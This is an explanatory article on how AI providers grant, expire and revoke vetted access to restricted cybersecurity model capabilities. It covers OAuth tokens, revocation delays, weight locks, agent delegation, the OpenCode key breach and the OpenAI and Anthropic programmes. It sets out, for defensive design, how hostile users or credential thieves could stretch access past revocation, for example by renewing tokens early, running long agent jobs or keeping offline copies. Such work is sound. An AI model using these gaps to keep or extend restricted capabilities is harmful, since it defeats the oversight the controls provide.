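# Time-limited access to restricted AI capabilities, and how access is revoked

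## What access, expiry and revocation mean for an AI capability

AI companies restrict some model capabilities to users they have vetted. The usual example is advanced help with finding and exploiting software flaws; another is specialist help in virology. Time-limited access expires after a fixed period unless the user renews it, and the company may also revoke it early. How well expiry or revocation works depends mostly on where the model runs and what the user copied while they had access.

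A hypothetical security firm tests its clients' networks by attacking them with permission. An AI provider checks the firm's identity and line of work, then approves it for one year to use a model that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than the public version. OpenAI runs a programme of this general kind, called Daybreak, though the one-year term here is invented. If nobody renews the firm's approval when the year ends, what exactly stops working?

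If the model runs on the provider's servers, the firm's next request for a working exploit after the approval ends will be refused, as it would be for any user without approval. The firm probably keeps its account, since OpenAI tells Daybreak users that losing approval does not delete their ChatGPT account or their existing chats. The firm also keeps the exploits, scripts and reports it saved during the year, because they are on its own disks. If the provider had instead given the firm the model's files, the model would run exactly as before, and the end of the approval would change only what the contract permits.

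### Basic terms

A *restricted capability* is something a model can do that its provider offers only to approved users. The provider may offer it through a separate model or through a looser setting on a model that everyone uses. OpenAI does both. Providers restrict cyber skills because they help both defenders and attackers. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI calls these capabilities force multipliers for defenders and acknowledges that malicious actors may want them for the same reason.

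A *credential* is data that proves to a service that its holder may use something. Two common forms are the API key, a long secret string that a customer's program sends with each request, and the access token, a similar string that usually expires quickly. The service can check the string but not who is sending it.

*Expiry* is the end of access at a time that the provider fixed when granting it. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of access before that time. A *lapsed user* is one whose access has expired without renewal. An expiry date can be included in the grant, so the machine that checks it needs only a correct clock, but a revocation has to reach every machine that decides whether to serve a request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard for cancelling tokens, requires cancellation to take effect at once but acknowledges that in practice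 some servers may have received it while others have not.

Expiry and revocation can be hard to distinguish. Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities, describes one way to time-limit a student's access to a research site, which is to add the student to the permitted group and schedule a task that removes them on the day after classes end. The student experiences this as expiry, but technically it is a revocation scheduled in advance, and access continues if the task fails to run.

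*Revocation delay* is the time between the decision to revoke access and the last moment when the user can use the capability. Suppose the provider decides at 10:05 to revoke the security firm's access, but the firm holds a token valid until 11:00 that the servers accept without checking whether it has been revoked. The delay is 55 minutes. If the servers instead look up the token's status at each request, the delay is only the time the status change takes to reach all of them. If the firm holds the model as ordinary files, the delay has no upper limit.

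### Weights, encryption and signatures

Training a model sets its *weights*, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it responds. The weights are stored as files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has the weights, software to run them and enough computing power can use the model without its maker's help, and can train it further.

Encryption turns a file into unreadable data that only the right *decryption key* can turn back. A provider can therefore distribute encrypted weights fairly freely and guard the short key instead. But Barker and Barker (2025) note in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that somebody who obtains a data-encryption key can read both past and future information encrypted with it. Changing the key protects only what the provider encrypts afterwards, so a user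 who already has the old key and a file encrypted with it can still decrypt that file.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer marks a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has been altered since. Signing does not hide the message. Providers use signatures to issue permissions that other machines can check on their own, such as a statement that a given customer may use the cyber model until 11:00. API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, notes that nobody can "un-sign" data already in circulation, so revoking a signed permission means giving the checking machine newer information than the permission contains. A machine with no network connection can't receive that information, which is why offline use is a recurring problem in this subject.

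### Where the capability sits

In the simplest arrangement, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user sends requests and receives outputs. The provider can refuse any future request, restore the standard safeguards, or retire the model, but it cannot recall outputs it has already sent. One model may be sold through several services. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), a paper on reviewing decisions made with AI, notes that access to the same hosted model can end at different times on different services. The paper discusses models that a provider retires, but a provider that wants to cut off one customer must also end that customer's access on each service.

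The model can also run on the customer's machine inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The provider ships encrypted weights and releases the decryption key only after it receives an *attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running. After delivery, the provider need not see individual requests. It can still withhold the key to the next version, or the next *lease*, a short-term permission that the machine must keep renewing to run the model. This control works only if the hardware keeps the weights and key secret and the software stops when the lease runs out, because the customer has the machine on its own premises and can unplug the network cable.

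The third case is an ordinary file. The provider has no technical control over a version it has delivered, though it can withhold later versions and technical support, and it can sue. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the current practice of keeping privileged capabilities behind closed services as fundamentally incompatible with releasing weights. It proposes giving everyone the same weights and using a compact secret key to rearrange about 5% of the parameters, which brings out a capability that the public arrangement does not show. A later section examines this kind of *weight lock*, which controls admission only. A user who has both the file and the *unlocking key* needs nothing more from the provider, so the provider has no later chance to revoke access by refusing a request.

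In all three arrangements, revoking access cuts off future service or future secrets but does not by itself remove what somebody has already copied. A *retained copy* is whatever the user still holds after access has ended, whether weights, keys or outputs. A provider can ask the user to delete it, but cannot normally verify deletion on a machine it does not control. Even an honest deletion may be incomplete. Barker and Barker warn that simply deleting a key might not obliterate it.

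### Who has to be stopped

An honest user whose term has ended is the easiest to stop. The risk is that they keep using the model or retain copies by accident, and even a weak control helps prevent that. When access ends, this user probably has a year's saved outputs, an API key in a configuration file, and perhaps an automated job that still calls the model every night. Refusing requests and sending a clear notice will deal with nearly all of this. If the user is a firm that holds the model weights as files, it will delete them when told to, although a copy may remain in a forgotten backup.

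An approved user who turns hostile is a much harder case, because they have full, legitimate access until it is revoked and may expect to lose it. They could use the time before revocation to save outputs in bulk, copy the files, create spare credentials, or take a protected machine off the network. Advance notice lets an honest user finish current work, but it also gives a hostile user time to prepare. A provider that suspects abuse would do better to cut access first and explain afterwards, and to keep the notice period for ordinary expiry.

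Someone who steals a valid credential starts with much less, typically one key or one logged-in session, but the service treats the thief as an approved customer. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reports on a rule meant to reduce this risk and explains that criminals can exploit trusted-user status through compromised accounts, which are sold on resale markets. Revocation works well against this thief when the provider hosts the model. The provider cancels the stolen credential, issues a new one to the real customer, and leaves the customer's approval in place. The loss is then whatever the thief obtained before somebody noticed. If the thief has already used the stolen login to download weights, cancelling it does not recover them.

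When access is cut off, an insider at the customer or the provider may hold copied files that no approval ever covered. An employee of the security firm could leave with exploit code and the firm's keys, or with the weights if the firm runs the model from ordinary files. An employee of the provider could take the unencrypted weights of a model that the company has only ever hosted, which would move the capability directly from the first location to the third. Closing the insider's account afterwards doesn't affect the copy, so protection has to come earlier, by limiting who can reach the material in readable form. For keys, Barker and Barker recommend confining readable copies to physically protected devices and preventing people from viewing them.

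So the same cut-off can work completely against one of these people and fail against another. A provider's claim that it "can revoke access" means little unless the provider specifies whose access and where the weights are.

### Why set a time limit at all

The best argument for expiry is that it works even when nobody has noticed a problem. Approval rests on facts about a user that can change. A firm may lose its testing contracts or be sold, or the employee whom the provider vetted may leave. Internet2 gives the example of a contractor on a campus building site, who receives a temporary identity that expires on the date in the contract. Providers can require users to report changes, as OpenAI does in the participant terms attached to *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of its application form. But this requirement is mainly effective with users who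 intend to comply. With an end date, the provider has to review the user again even if nobody has reported a change.

Expiry also limits the harm from theft. Barker and Barker define a key's cryptoperiod as the period during which an organisation authorises its use. Its purposes, they say, include limiting the exposure if a single key is compromised and limiting the time available for attempts to reach the key. Where they prefer one year to two, it is mainly because unauthorised access is more likely to happen within two years than within one. They also regard an undetected compromise as the worst kind. Revocation cannot help against a theft that nobody has detected, but expiry still ends the thief's access, provided the thief cannot renew it.

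Access can also stay open because people forget about it. A tester might leave a key in an old script, and the key still works after the project closes. Lodderstedt and colleagues cite the abuse of abandoned tokens as one reason to have a way to cancel them, since a valid authorisation may otherwise persist without the user knowing. Cancelling a token depends on somebody remembering that it exists, so a forgotten token stays valid unless it has an end date.

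A time limit can also reduce how much material a user extracts, but only if the rate of use is limited too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends both limits for outside evaluators who inspect sensitive material, to lower the risk of large-scale extraction. It cites as precedent the rate-limited access that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, had to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. Without a rate limit, a determined user could collect a great deal in a week, and shortening the term would mostly encourage them to collect it faster.

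### What time limits cost

A penetration test or a response to a live intrusion that runs past the renewal date stops partway through. Honest users also lose access when the approval process fails, and every scheduled renewal creates another chance for that to happen. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user described losing access after more than a month without having changed their account or subscription. OpenAI has acknowledged removing access from a group of individual accounts after an error in its verification process. It told those it asked to verify again that reapplying did not guarantee approval.

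Renewal takes effort on both sides, and past some point shorter terms make security worse. Barker and Barker describe the cost of changing keys as "painfully high" in some cases, such as when a very large number of keys are spread across many holders. They favour short periods in general, but warn that frequent manual changes may increase the risk of exposing the key, and that short periods may be counterproductive where the main concern is interrupted service and renewal is prone to error. Approvals probably have a similar problem. A reviewer with hundreds of monthly renewals to process will start approving them without the fresh look that justified the time limit.

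The drawbacks of depending on the issuer are harder to quantify. A user can renew access only if the provider is still in business, reachable and willing. Losing access also limits what the user can check later. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* distinguishes the record of a model's answers, which can last for years, from the ability to find out how the same model would respond to a different input, which ends with access. If a client disputes one of the security firm's findings eighteen months later, the firm can produce the transcript but cannot rerun the test.

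Some of these drawbacks shrink when the provider sets two time limits. It can approve the firm for a year, so that people review the case once, and have its servers issue tokens that last an hour and that the firm's software renews automatically. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention short-lived, refreshable tokens as one way to limit how long a revoked permission stays usable. If the provider stops renewing the tokens, access ends within the hour. The firm's machines have to reach the provider every hour, but when the provider hosts the model, they need a connection to use it anyway.

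## Expiring credentials for models that the provider hosts

A provider that hosts the model can grant approval for one year and, under that approval, issue tokens that each last an hour. It can do this with OAuth 2.0, a family of internet standards that web services have used for years to issue, check and cancel tokens.

### One request, from sign-in to answer

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the core standard. It separates the authorization server, which issues tokens, from the resource server, which holds what the user wants to access. For a hosted model, the resource server is a *gateway*, the machine in front of the model that accepts or rejects each request. Suppose an employee of the security firm wants the cyber model to examine a client's login page.

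1. The employee signs in to the authorization server (OpenAI's Daybreak users need a hardware-backed passkey for this). The server confirms who they are and that the firm's approval is current.
2. The server sends the firm's software two credentials. The *access token* opens the gateway and, in this example, lasts an hour. The *refresh token* lasts much longer, but its only use is to obtain new access tokens.
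3. The software sends the prompt to the gateway along with the access token.
4. The gateway checks the signature on the token, compares the expiry time with its own clock, and reads the token's *scope*, the list of things the token permits. If the cyber model is on the list, the gateway passes the prompt on.
5. The model answers through the gateway.
6. An hour later the gateway rejects the token. The tutorial *Refresh Tokens* shows a typical reply, an error with the description "The access token expired". The software then presents the refresh token to the authorization server, receives a new access token and repeats the request. The employee probably notices nothing.

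The time limit takes effect in step 6, because each renewal lets the provider decide again whether to grant access. The provider can also renew only part of the access. Hardt allows the new access token to have a narrower scope than the old one, so the provider can drop the cyber model from the list and leave the firm's ordinary account working.

Splitting the credential in two also limits what a leak exposes. The firm sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, so a thief who reads the gateway's logs finds access tokens that expire within the hour. A thief who steals the refresh token from the firm's machine can keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes that token. To make this harder, the authorization server can require the firm's software to prove its identity at each renewal, for example with a password. Hardt notes that changing this password stops a thief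 from using stolen refresh tokens and is much faster than revoking each token individually.

Refresh tokens are optional under the standard. A provider could leave them out for its most dangerous capabilities and make a person sign in again whenever the access token expires. This would work much better for an analyst at a desk than for an unattended overnight job.

### Static API keys

An API key replaces this exchange with a single secret that the customer's program sends with every request. Many keys never expire, so a key that somebody copied two years ago can still work.

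Hardt's explanation of why OAuth was needed also applies well to API keys. Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside service to fetch their data had to give it their password. The service stored the password and could use it without any limit on time or scope, and the owner could not cut off one service without changing the password, which cut off all of them. A firm that pastes one API key into five coding tools has a similar problem. If one tool is breached, the firm has to cancel the key and put a new one in the other four.

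API keys remain common because they are simple and because an unattended program cannot tap a passkey. OAuth lets such a program prove its own identity to an authorization server and receive tokens that expire soon. The proof is often another long-lived secret, so some of the risk remains. But the program sends that secret only to the authorization server, and the more exposed machines handle only the short-lived tokens.

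A provider can also put an end date on an API key, or have the gateway check the key's status at every request. Such a key can be as easy to revoke as a token. In practice, though, tokens normally expire, while a customer who creates an API key often has to ask for an end date.

### Checking a token alone or looking it up

Access tokens come in two designs. A self-contained token contains its permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer, and a gateway with the issuer's public key can check it without contacting another server. The other design is a string that points to a record on the authorization server, so the gateway has to request the record from that server.

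As API Evangelist points out, a self-contained token works until it expires, even after the provider has disabled the account or declared the device compromised. Binding the token to one machine stops a thief from using a stolen copy elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a user whose access the provider has revoked, because that user is still on the machine the token is bound to.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises a live check on tokens. The gateway sends the token to the authorization server, which must run every applicable check, including whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether that gateway may accept it. The server then reports whether the token is active. If it is inactive, the server should not say why, to avoid disclosing its internal state, so a provider that wants to tell a customer why access stopped needs another channel.

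The live check lets a revocation take effect at the next request, but it makes the service always depend on the authorization server. If that server fails, the gateway must refuse everyone or admit people it cannot check. For a restricted capability, it should refuse everyone. A gateway that only verifies signed tokens would keep working through a short outage of the authorization server.

The revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A provider can therefore follow the standard, cancel a user's refresh token, and still leave the current access token working until it expires. Under the standard, the software that holds the token sends the cancellation request, typically because a user has logged out or uninstalled the software. A hostile customer won't send one, so the provider has to cancel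 the token itself, which the standard permits at any time.

#### Cached answers

A gateway can reduce the load of live checks by caching each result for a while. If each of 100,000 users sends a request every ten seconds, the authorization server must handle 10,000 checks a second. Caching each result for a minute reduces that to about 1,700, provided the gateways share one cache.

With caching, a revoked token can still work for a short period because the gateway is relying on an answer from before the revocation. Richer warns of this and suggests that highly sensitive services can turn caching off. If the answer includes the token's expiry time, the standard forbids the gateway from keeping the answer past that time, so caching should not extend the token's original term.

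Revocation takes longer to take full effect when several gateways cache credential checks separately. With a one-minute cache, a single gateway keeps using its old result for 30 seconds on average after a revocation. A user who can reach ten gateways keeps access until the last one refreshes. If the gateways refresh at unrelated times, that takes 60 × 10/11 seconds on average, or about 55 seconds.

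#### Revocation lists

The provider can instead send every gateway a list of revoked tokens. Each gateway checks the signature and expiry as before, then looks for the token's identifier on its local copy of the list. Requests don't wait for the authorization server, and the revocation delay is the time the list takes to arrive.

Short token lifetimes keep the revocation list small because the provider can drop each entry once its token would have expired. If the provider revokes 1,000 tokens a day at an even rate, with half their lifetime left on average, the list holds about 21 entries at any moment for one-hour tokens and about 15,000 for 30-day tokens. A gateway that stops receiving updates is more worrying than a long list, because it will keep accepting revoked tokens without showing any fault. The gateway should stop serving the restricted model once its copy of the list passes a certain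 age.

#### Changing the permission behind the token

Some systems revoke access by changing what a credential permits, without changing the credential itself. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes credentials for Amazon's cloud that last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. To stop misuse before a credential expires, the customer must change the permissions of the user or role behind it. This works where the service checks current permissions on each request. For a model provider, the equivalent would be a gateway that uses the token only to identify the user, then checks whether that user is still approved.

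### How long access continues after a revocation

Suppose the gateway verifies tokens on its own, each token lasts for a time L, and the software renews a token only when it expires. The provider revokes access by refusing further renewals, starting at a moment unrelated to this cycle. If the current token has already been in use for a time t, the remaining access is L − t. Since t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and L, the remaining access averages L/2 and is never more than L.

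The refusal also takes time to reach every server that issues tokens, a propagation delay d. Until it does, the user might obtain one more full-lifetime token from a server that has not yet received the refusal. The average revocation delay is then L/2 + d, and the maximum is L + d.

The table leaves out d and assumes that 100,000 users stay connected around the clock.

| Token lifetime | Average remaining access | Maximum remaining access | Renewals per day | Renewals per second |
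|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 28.8 million | 333 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2.4 million | 28 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | about 3,300 | 0.04 |

The five-minute row is based on 288 renewals per user per day. Real traffic would be lower because most users don't work around the clock. Even 333 renewals a second is probably manageable for a company that already serves a large model to the same users, because a renewal needs much less computation than an answer.

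Interruptions may be the more serious drawback of short-lived tokens. If the authorization server goes down for ten minutes, every user with a five-minute token loses access before the server recovers. With one-hour tokens, only about one user in six does. A provider that chooses very short token lifetimes needs an authorization server that almost never fails.

The average of L/2 also assumes that the user doesn't renew tokens early. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe access tokens that the software can refresh at any time, which a user who expects to lose access could exploit. Software that renews a one-hour token every minute always holds a token with 59 to 60 minutes left, which raises the average remaining access from 30 minutes to 59.5. The provider can prevent this by refusing renewals until a token is close to expiry. Otherwise, it should plan for L rather than L/2 if it expects the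 user to be hostile.

For a restricted cyber model, it seems reasonable to combine signed tokens that expire after about five minutes with a revocation list pushed to gateways. The list normally cuts off access within seconds, and expiry limits how long a revoked token keeps working if a gateway misses an update.

### What a token check misses

#### Jobs that are already running

A gateway usually checks the token when a request arrives. That is enough for a short answer, but an AI agent may work for hours on one instruction. Suppose the security firm starts a six-hour job at 10:00 and the provider revokes its access at 10:05. If nothing checks the firm's status again, the job runs until 16:00, even though the token expired hours earlier and the gateway has refused every new request.

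The maximum revocation delay is therefore L + d + J, where J is the longest time a job can run between checks. If J is six hours, cutting L from an hour to five minutes still leaves a maximum delay of more than six hours.

The provider can reduce J by checking again each time the agent calls the model or uses a tool. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between AI agents and the applications they operate, and requires the revocation of a key to take effect immediately on all endpoints. A related gap arises when a person approves an agent's proposed change hours later, because the data may have changed in the meantime. An optional part of the specification makes the server compare the current state with the earlier one just before it acts, and refuse if they differ. A provider could include the user's approval in this comparison.

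Frequent checks can be fast. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) places checks at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. The prototype makes each decision in a few millionths of a second. That measurement covers only the core of the policy engine, so checks would take longer if the provider fetched the user's status over a network at every point.

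Stopping an agent midway has risks. For example, an agent testing a client's network might have changed a setting and not yet restored it. Tallam's design includes blocking the agent's next action, pausing the agent and rolling back a completed action. When an honest firm's term ends, allowing the agent a short period only to clean up would probably do more good than harm, but a provider that suspects abuse should stop the job at once.

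#### Sub-agents with delegated tokens

An agent may divide its work among other agents and give each its own token. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give the example of a holiday booking. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator authorizes a flight-booking agent to reserve tickets up to $1,500. Each delegation can only narrow the permission, and the airline's service checks the whole chain of delegations before it acts.

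By the same principle, whoever issues a sub-agent's token must set it to expire no later than its parent token. Tallam builds this limit into the definition of an agent's authority, which includes only the unexpired permissions that every member of the delegation chain holds.

Revocation delays accumulate if a token can outlast the one used to issue it. Suppose a coordinating agent receives a one-hour token just before its user loses access at 10:05. Shortly before 11:05, it issues a one-hour token to a sub-agent, which does the same for another sub-agent shortly before 12:05. The last token works until about 13:05, three hours after the user lost access. If no token can outlast the one used to issue it, all three expire by 11:05.

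The rule covers expiry but does not by itself speed up early revocation. If the provider revokes the coordinator's token at 10:20, a sub-agent's signed token may still pass its checks until 11:05. Subramanian and Sengupta consider three remedies:

- Agents can use tokens that last about five minutes and refresh them, with the refresh failing if somebody has revoked the permission.
- Each token can include a reference to its parent, so that the service can check every link up to the original grant. Revoking one token then disables everything below it, but a deeper chain takes longer to check.
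- The issuer can publish a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value against which a service can test whether a token is still in the valid set. They acknowledge that this is complex to manage.

They consider it extremely hard or even impossible to revoke a token that the receiving service checks entirely offline, and they think the extra delay of an online check is acceptable in most cases. Their paper is a design proposal, and it is still unclear how much delay a long chain would add in practice. For a hosted model, I expect the delay to be small compared with the time the model takes to answer.

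#### Several credentials for one user

By the end of its year, the security firm might have an API key for its nightly scan, open sessions for two employees, and another key stored with an outside coding service. Revoking one of these leaves the others working. Under Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard, the server's policy partly determines whether revoking one token also revokes related ones. The provider needs to record which approval each credential was issued under, and to revoke all the credentials from that approval together.

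In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a standard way to revoke all of a user's existing tokens at once. A security tool or an outside identity provider sends one request, and the authorization server revokes the tokens and makes the user sign in again before it issues more. The proposal was a working draft with an expiry date of 29 August 2026. API keys issued outside the token system would still need to be revoked separately.

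Several people can also use one credential. OpenCode Console, a service for teams of programmers, stores a team's API keys and uses them to send members' requests to the AI companies. Members don't see the keys, which stay off their laptops. When an employee leaves, the team has to remove that person from the Console, because the AI company sees only the team's key and will keep accepting it.

### Keys that outlive their purpose

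Leaked credentials often stay valid for years. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* that 70% of the valid secrets it had detected in public repositories in 2022 were still active. The figure covers many kinds of credential besides AI keys, but it suggests that owners either don't notice a leak or don't act on it. An expiry date would help in both cases.

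Even after the owner deletes a key, it can keep working for minutes. Aikido Security, a cybersecurity company, tested this by creating Google API keys, deleting them and then sending three to five requests a second until no valid response had come back for several minutes. The median delay across ten trials over two days was about 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. CyberInsider gives a range from nearly eight minutes to almost 23. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* points out that Google's console shows the key as deleted immediately, so the owner has no sign that it still works.

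Aikido ran only ten trials and found that the server's location affected the results, so the comparison with Google's other credentials is more informative than the exact median. Deleting a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model, took effect in about one minute, and deleting a service-account key, which identifies a program, took about five seconds. Google can evidently spread a deletion quickly across its network, but it closed Aikido's report as "won't fix".

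These delays matter even for a provider that uses short tokens. A five-minute access token stolen without its refresh token would have expired before the fastest of the ten deletions took effect. But if a revocation took 16 minutes to reach the servers that renew tokens, the average revocation delay with five-minute tokens would be 18.5 minutes. The provider could then reduce the delay far more by speeding up propagation than by shortening tokens.

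#### The OpenCode Console breach

On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console. The company notified affected users the next day, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the incident affected 1.4% of Console users, and that the attackers reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The system held users' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

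Some users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, citing TechCrunch, also reports that Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, in which attackers use models' answers to train another model. Some experts doubted this because nobody had shown that the attackers used the stolen keys for distillation.

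The keys still worked after the system that stored them was shut down. Whoever shuts down such a system can delete its copies of the keys, but a key with no expiry date still works for anyone who has already copied it. OAuth tokens would have given the providers a better way to respond. If the Console had held refresh tokens that worked only with its own password, each provider could have disabled all the stolen tokens by changing that one password, even if the attackers had stolen it too.

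According to Infosecurity Magazine, the software security company Safeguard advises users to list every key they ever stored in the Console, including those that colleagues added, and to create replacements before revoking the old keys. This order avoids an outage but leaves a thief with access in the meantime, so a user who already sees fraudulent charges should probably revoke first. Safeguard also recommends testing that the old keys fail. Given Aikido's results, one error message is weak evidence because another server may still accept the key, so the user should keep testing for perhaps half an hour.

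Services that handle other people's keys can at least hold them for less time. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website for checking mathematical proofs that lets users connect an AI model with their own API key. The site cites the OpenCode breach as an example of the risk. It keeps keys only in memory and deletes them when the session expires, after 100 minutes by default, so an attacker who breaks in after that won't find them. But the key remains valid at the AI company, so the site's privacy policy recommends disabling or replacing it after use.

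### Shorter lifetimes for web certificates

The web is already making a similar change on a large scale. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of these certificates in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029.

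One reason is that revocation works poorly for certificates. The issuer doesn't control how carefully browsers check for revoked certificates, so a stolen key may remain useful until the certificate expires. By the same arithmetic as for tokens, a certificate whose key is stolen at a random moment has an average of 199 days left under the old limit and 23.5 days under the 2029 limit.

Revocation is much easier for a model provider, because it runs the gateways and can make all of them check for revoked credentials. Its users are already online, so it can also issue credentials that expire much sooner.

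Shorter-lived certificates are practical only because software renews them. Subramanian and Sengupta credit Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, with making certificates cheap or free to obtain and manage. But automatic renewal mainly confirms that the applicant still controls the domain, and nobody considers whether the site should still have a certificate. Tokens can have the same weakness. If the authorization server renews a five-minute token without checking that the user is still approved, a forgotten script can keep its access for years.

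## How restricted-access programmes grant, renew and withdraw access

An authorization server should check a user's approval record before it renews a token. The people who maintain that record decide who qualifies, what each user has to prove, and what prompts another review. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for cybersecurity users and publish much of how they make these decisions. Neither publishes an end date for an approval, so access normally ends because a user stops meeting a requirement, the company intervenes, or the model is no longer available.

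### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, which OpenAI also calls Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, the only tier individuals can apply for, covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. It makes several general-purpose models refuse fewer cyber requests. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks, including penetration tests and exploit development, and adds models specialised for cyber work. Every Red organisation can use one of these models, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but needs further approval from OpenAI to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

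The hypothetical security firm would need Red and probably also a place in a separate partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, ordinary Daybreak access does not cover security services that a company offers to outsiders. OpenAI directs firms that offer such services to the partner programme.

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords and emailed codes with passkeys or security keys. At least one key must be a physical device whose secret cannot be copied. Persona, an outside verification company, then checks the applicant's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes this as a government ID check plus other signals, such as the health of the user's device.

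An organisation fills in an intake form, Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then makes its own decision. Red organisations must also enforce single sign-on, so employees reach the service through their company login. When the organisation disables a departing employee's login, that person can no longer sign in to Daybreak.

OpenAI also requires an IP allowlist by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, so the gateway accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. A thief who copies the customer's API key can't use it from an unregistered address, but an intruder already inside the customer's network can.

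#### Three switches

Approval alone changes nothing. Before a Daybreak user gets a less restricted answer, three things have to happen:

1. OpenAI approves the organisation for a tier.
2. An owner at the customer turns that tier on for a particular API project, or for a group of employees. Everything starts switched off.
3. The user, or the user's software, turns Daybreak on for the request.

The second switch lets the customer revoke access itself, so the security firm can drop one tester from the approved group without asking OpenAI. OpenAI tells customers to allow about 10 minutes for a change to employee access and up to 15 for an API project. Those figures come from instructions for turning access on, but if turning it off takes as long, the customer has to plan for the same delay when revoking access.

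The third switch mostly prevents accidents. With earlier models, a program that omitted the Daybreak setting from its request received the highest tier available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, a program that omits the setting gets the standard safeguards. A forgotten script that moves to the new model therefore loses its extra permissions unless somebody adds the setting. The switch does nothing to stop a hostile user, who can add the setting too.

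#### How a Daybreak approval ends

OpenAI publishes no end date or renewal interval for either tier. It can still reopen a case at any time, because applicants must be willing to provide more information both before and after they receive access.

The participant terms that OpenAI attaches to the Telugu edition of its application form let it suspend or terminate access without a refund, ask for new documents, or add conditions, all "in its sole discretion". A customer that fails to report a change in its details commits a material breach. But the terms don't require anyone to check whether a firm that qualified two years ago still qualifies.

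The hardware-key deadline was the closest thing to a scheduled renewal, because every individual user had to act by a fixed date or lose the capability. OpenAI first told these users to register a physical key by 1 September 2026, then moved the date to 1 October. Biometric Update reported that anyone who missed the deadline would keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access. However, users only had to show that they had a suitable key, so someone who had left security work years ago could still meet the requirement.

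The requirement to have a qualifying key continues after the deadline. A user who no longer has one on the account, or who turns off Advanced Account Security, can lose approval. Fixing the setting doesn't restore approval, so the user has to verify their identity again and reapply. Losing one of two keys is less serious, because the user can sign in with the other. A user who has lost every sign-in method can start recovery with a saved recovery key. Recovery involves a 48-hour wait, and starting it does not by itself end the approval.

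#### When the model goes away

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave 88 days' notice that it will remove the model gpt-5.5-cyber-preview from its API on 1 February 2027. OpenAI's published retirement policy for developers allows as little as two weeks' notice for preview models.

OpenAI advises users to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, which for a Red organisation is at least GPT-5.6 Cyber. Some customers hold an older approval that covers only GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI has said that this does not include Red. Unless these customers obtain Red approval before February, the retirement will end their API access to specialised cyber models, just as an expiry date would.

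Several newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so a Blue approval could cover fewer and fewer models as OpenAI retires older ones, even if no one revokes it. This may not happen, because OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra, its flagship model, to Blue users.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's equivalent had a single level of access until October 2026. In an approval email from that period, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing and similar work for one account. A customer with several accounts had to apply for each. Anthropic kept its blocks on ransomware development and mass data theft. The email gave no end date for the approval, but Anthropic reserved the right to revoke or narrow it if the customer went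 beyond the uses it had described.

The programme has had three tiers since 6 October (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access is open to individuals and resembles Blue. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and each can have up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and is for attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier together with the US government. The security firm would need Red Team Access and a separate approval to use the model on its clients' behalf.

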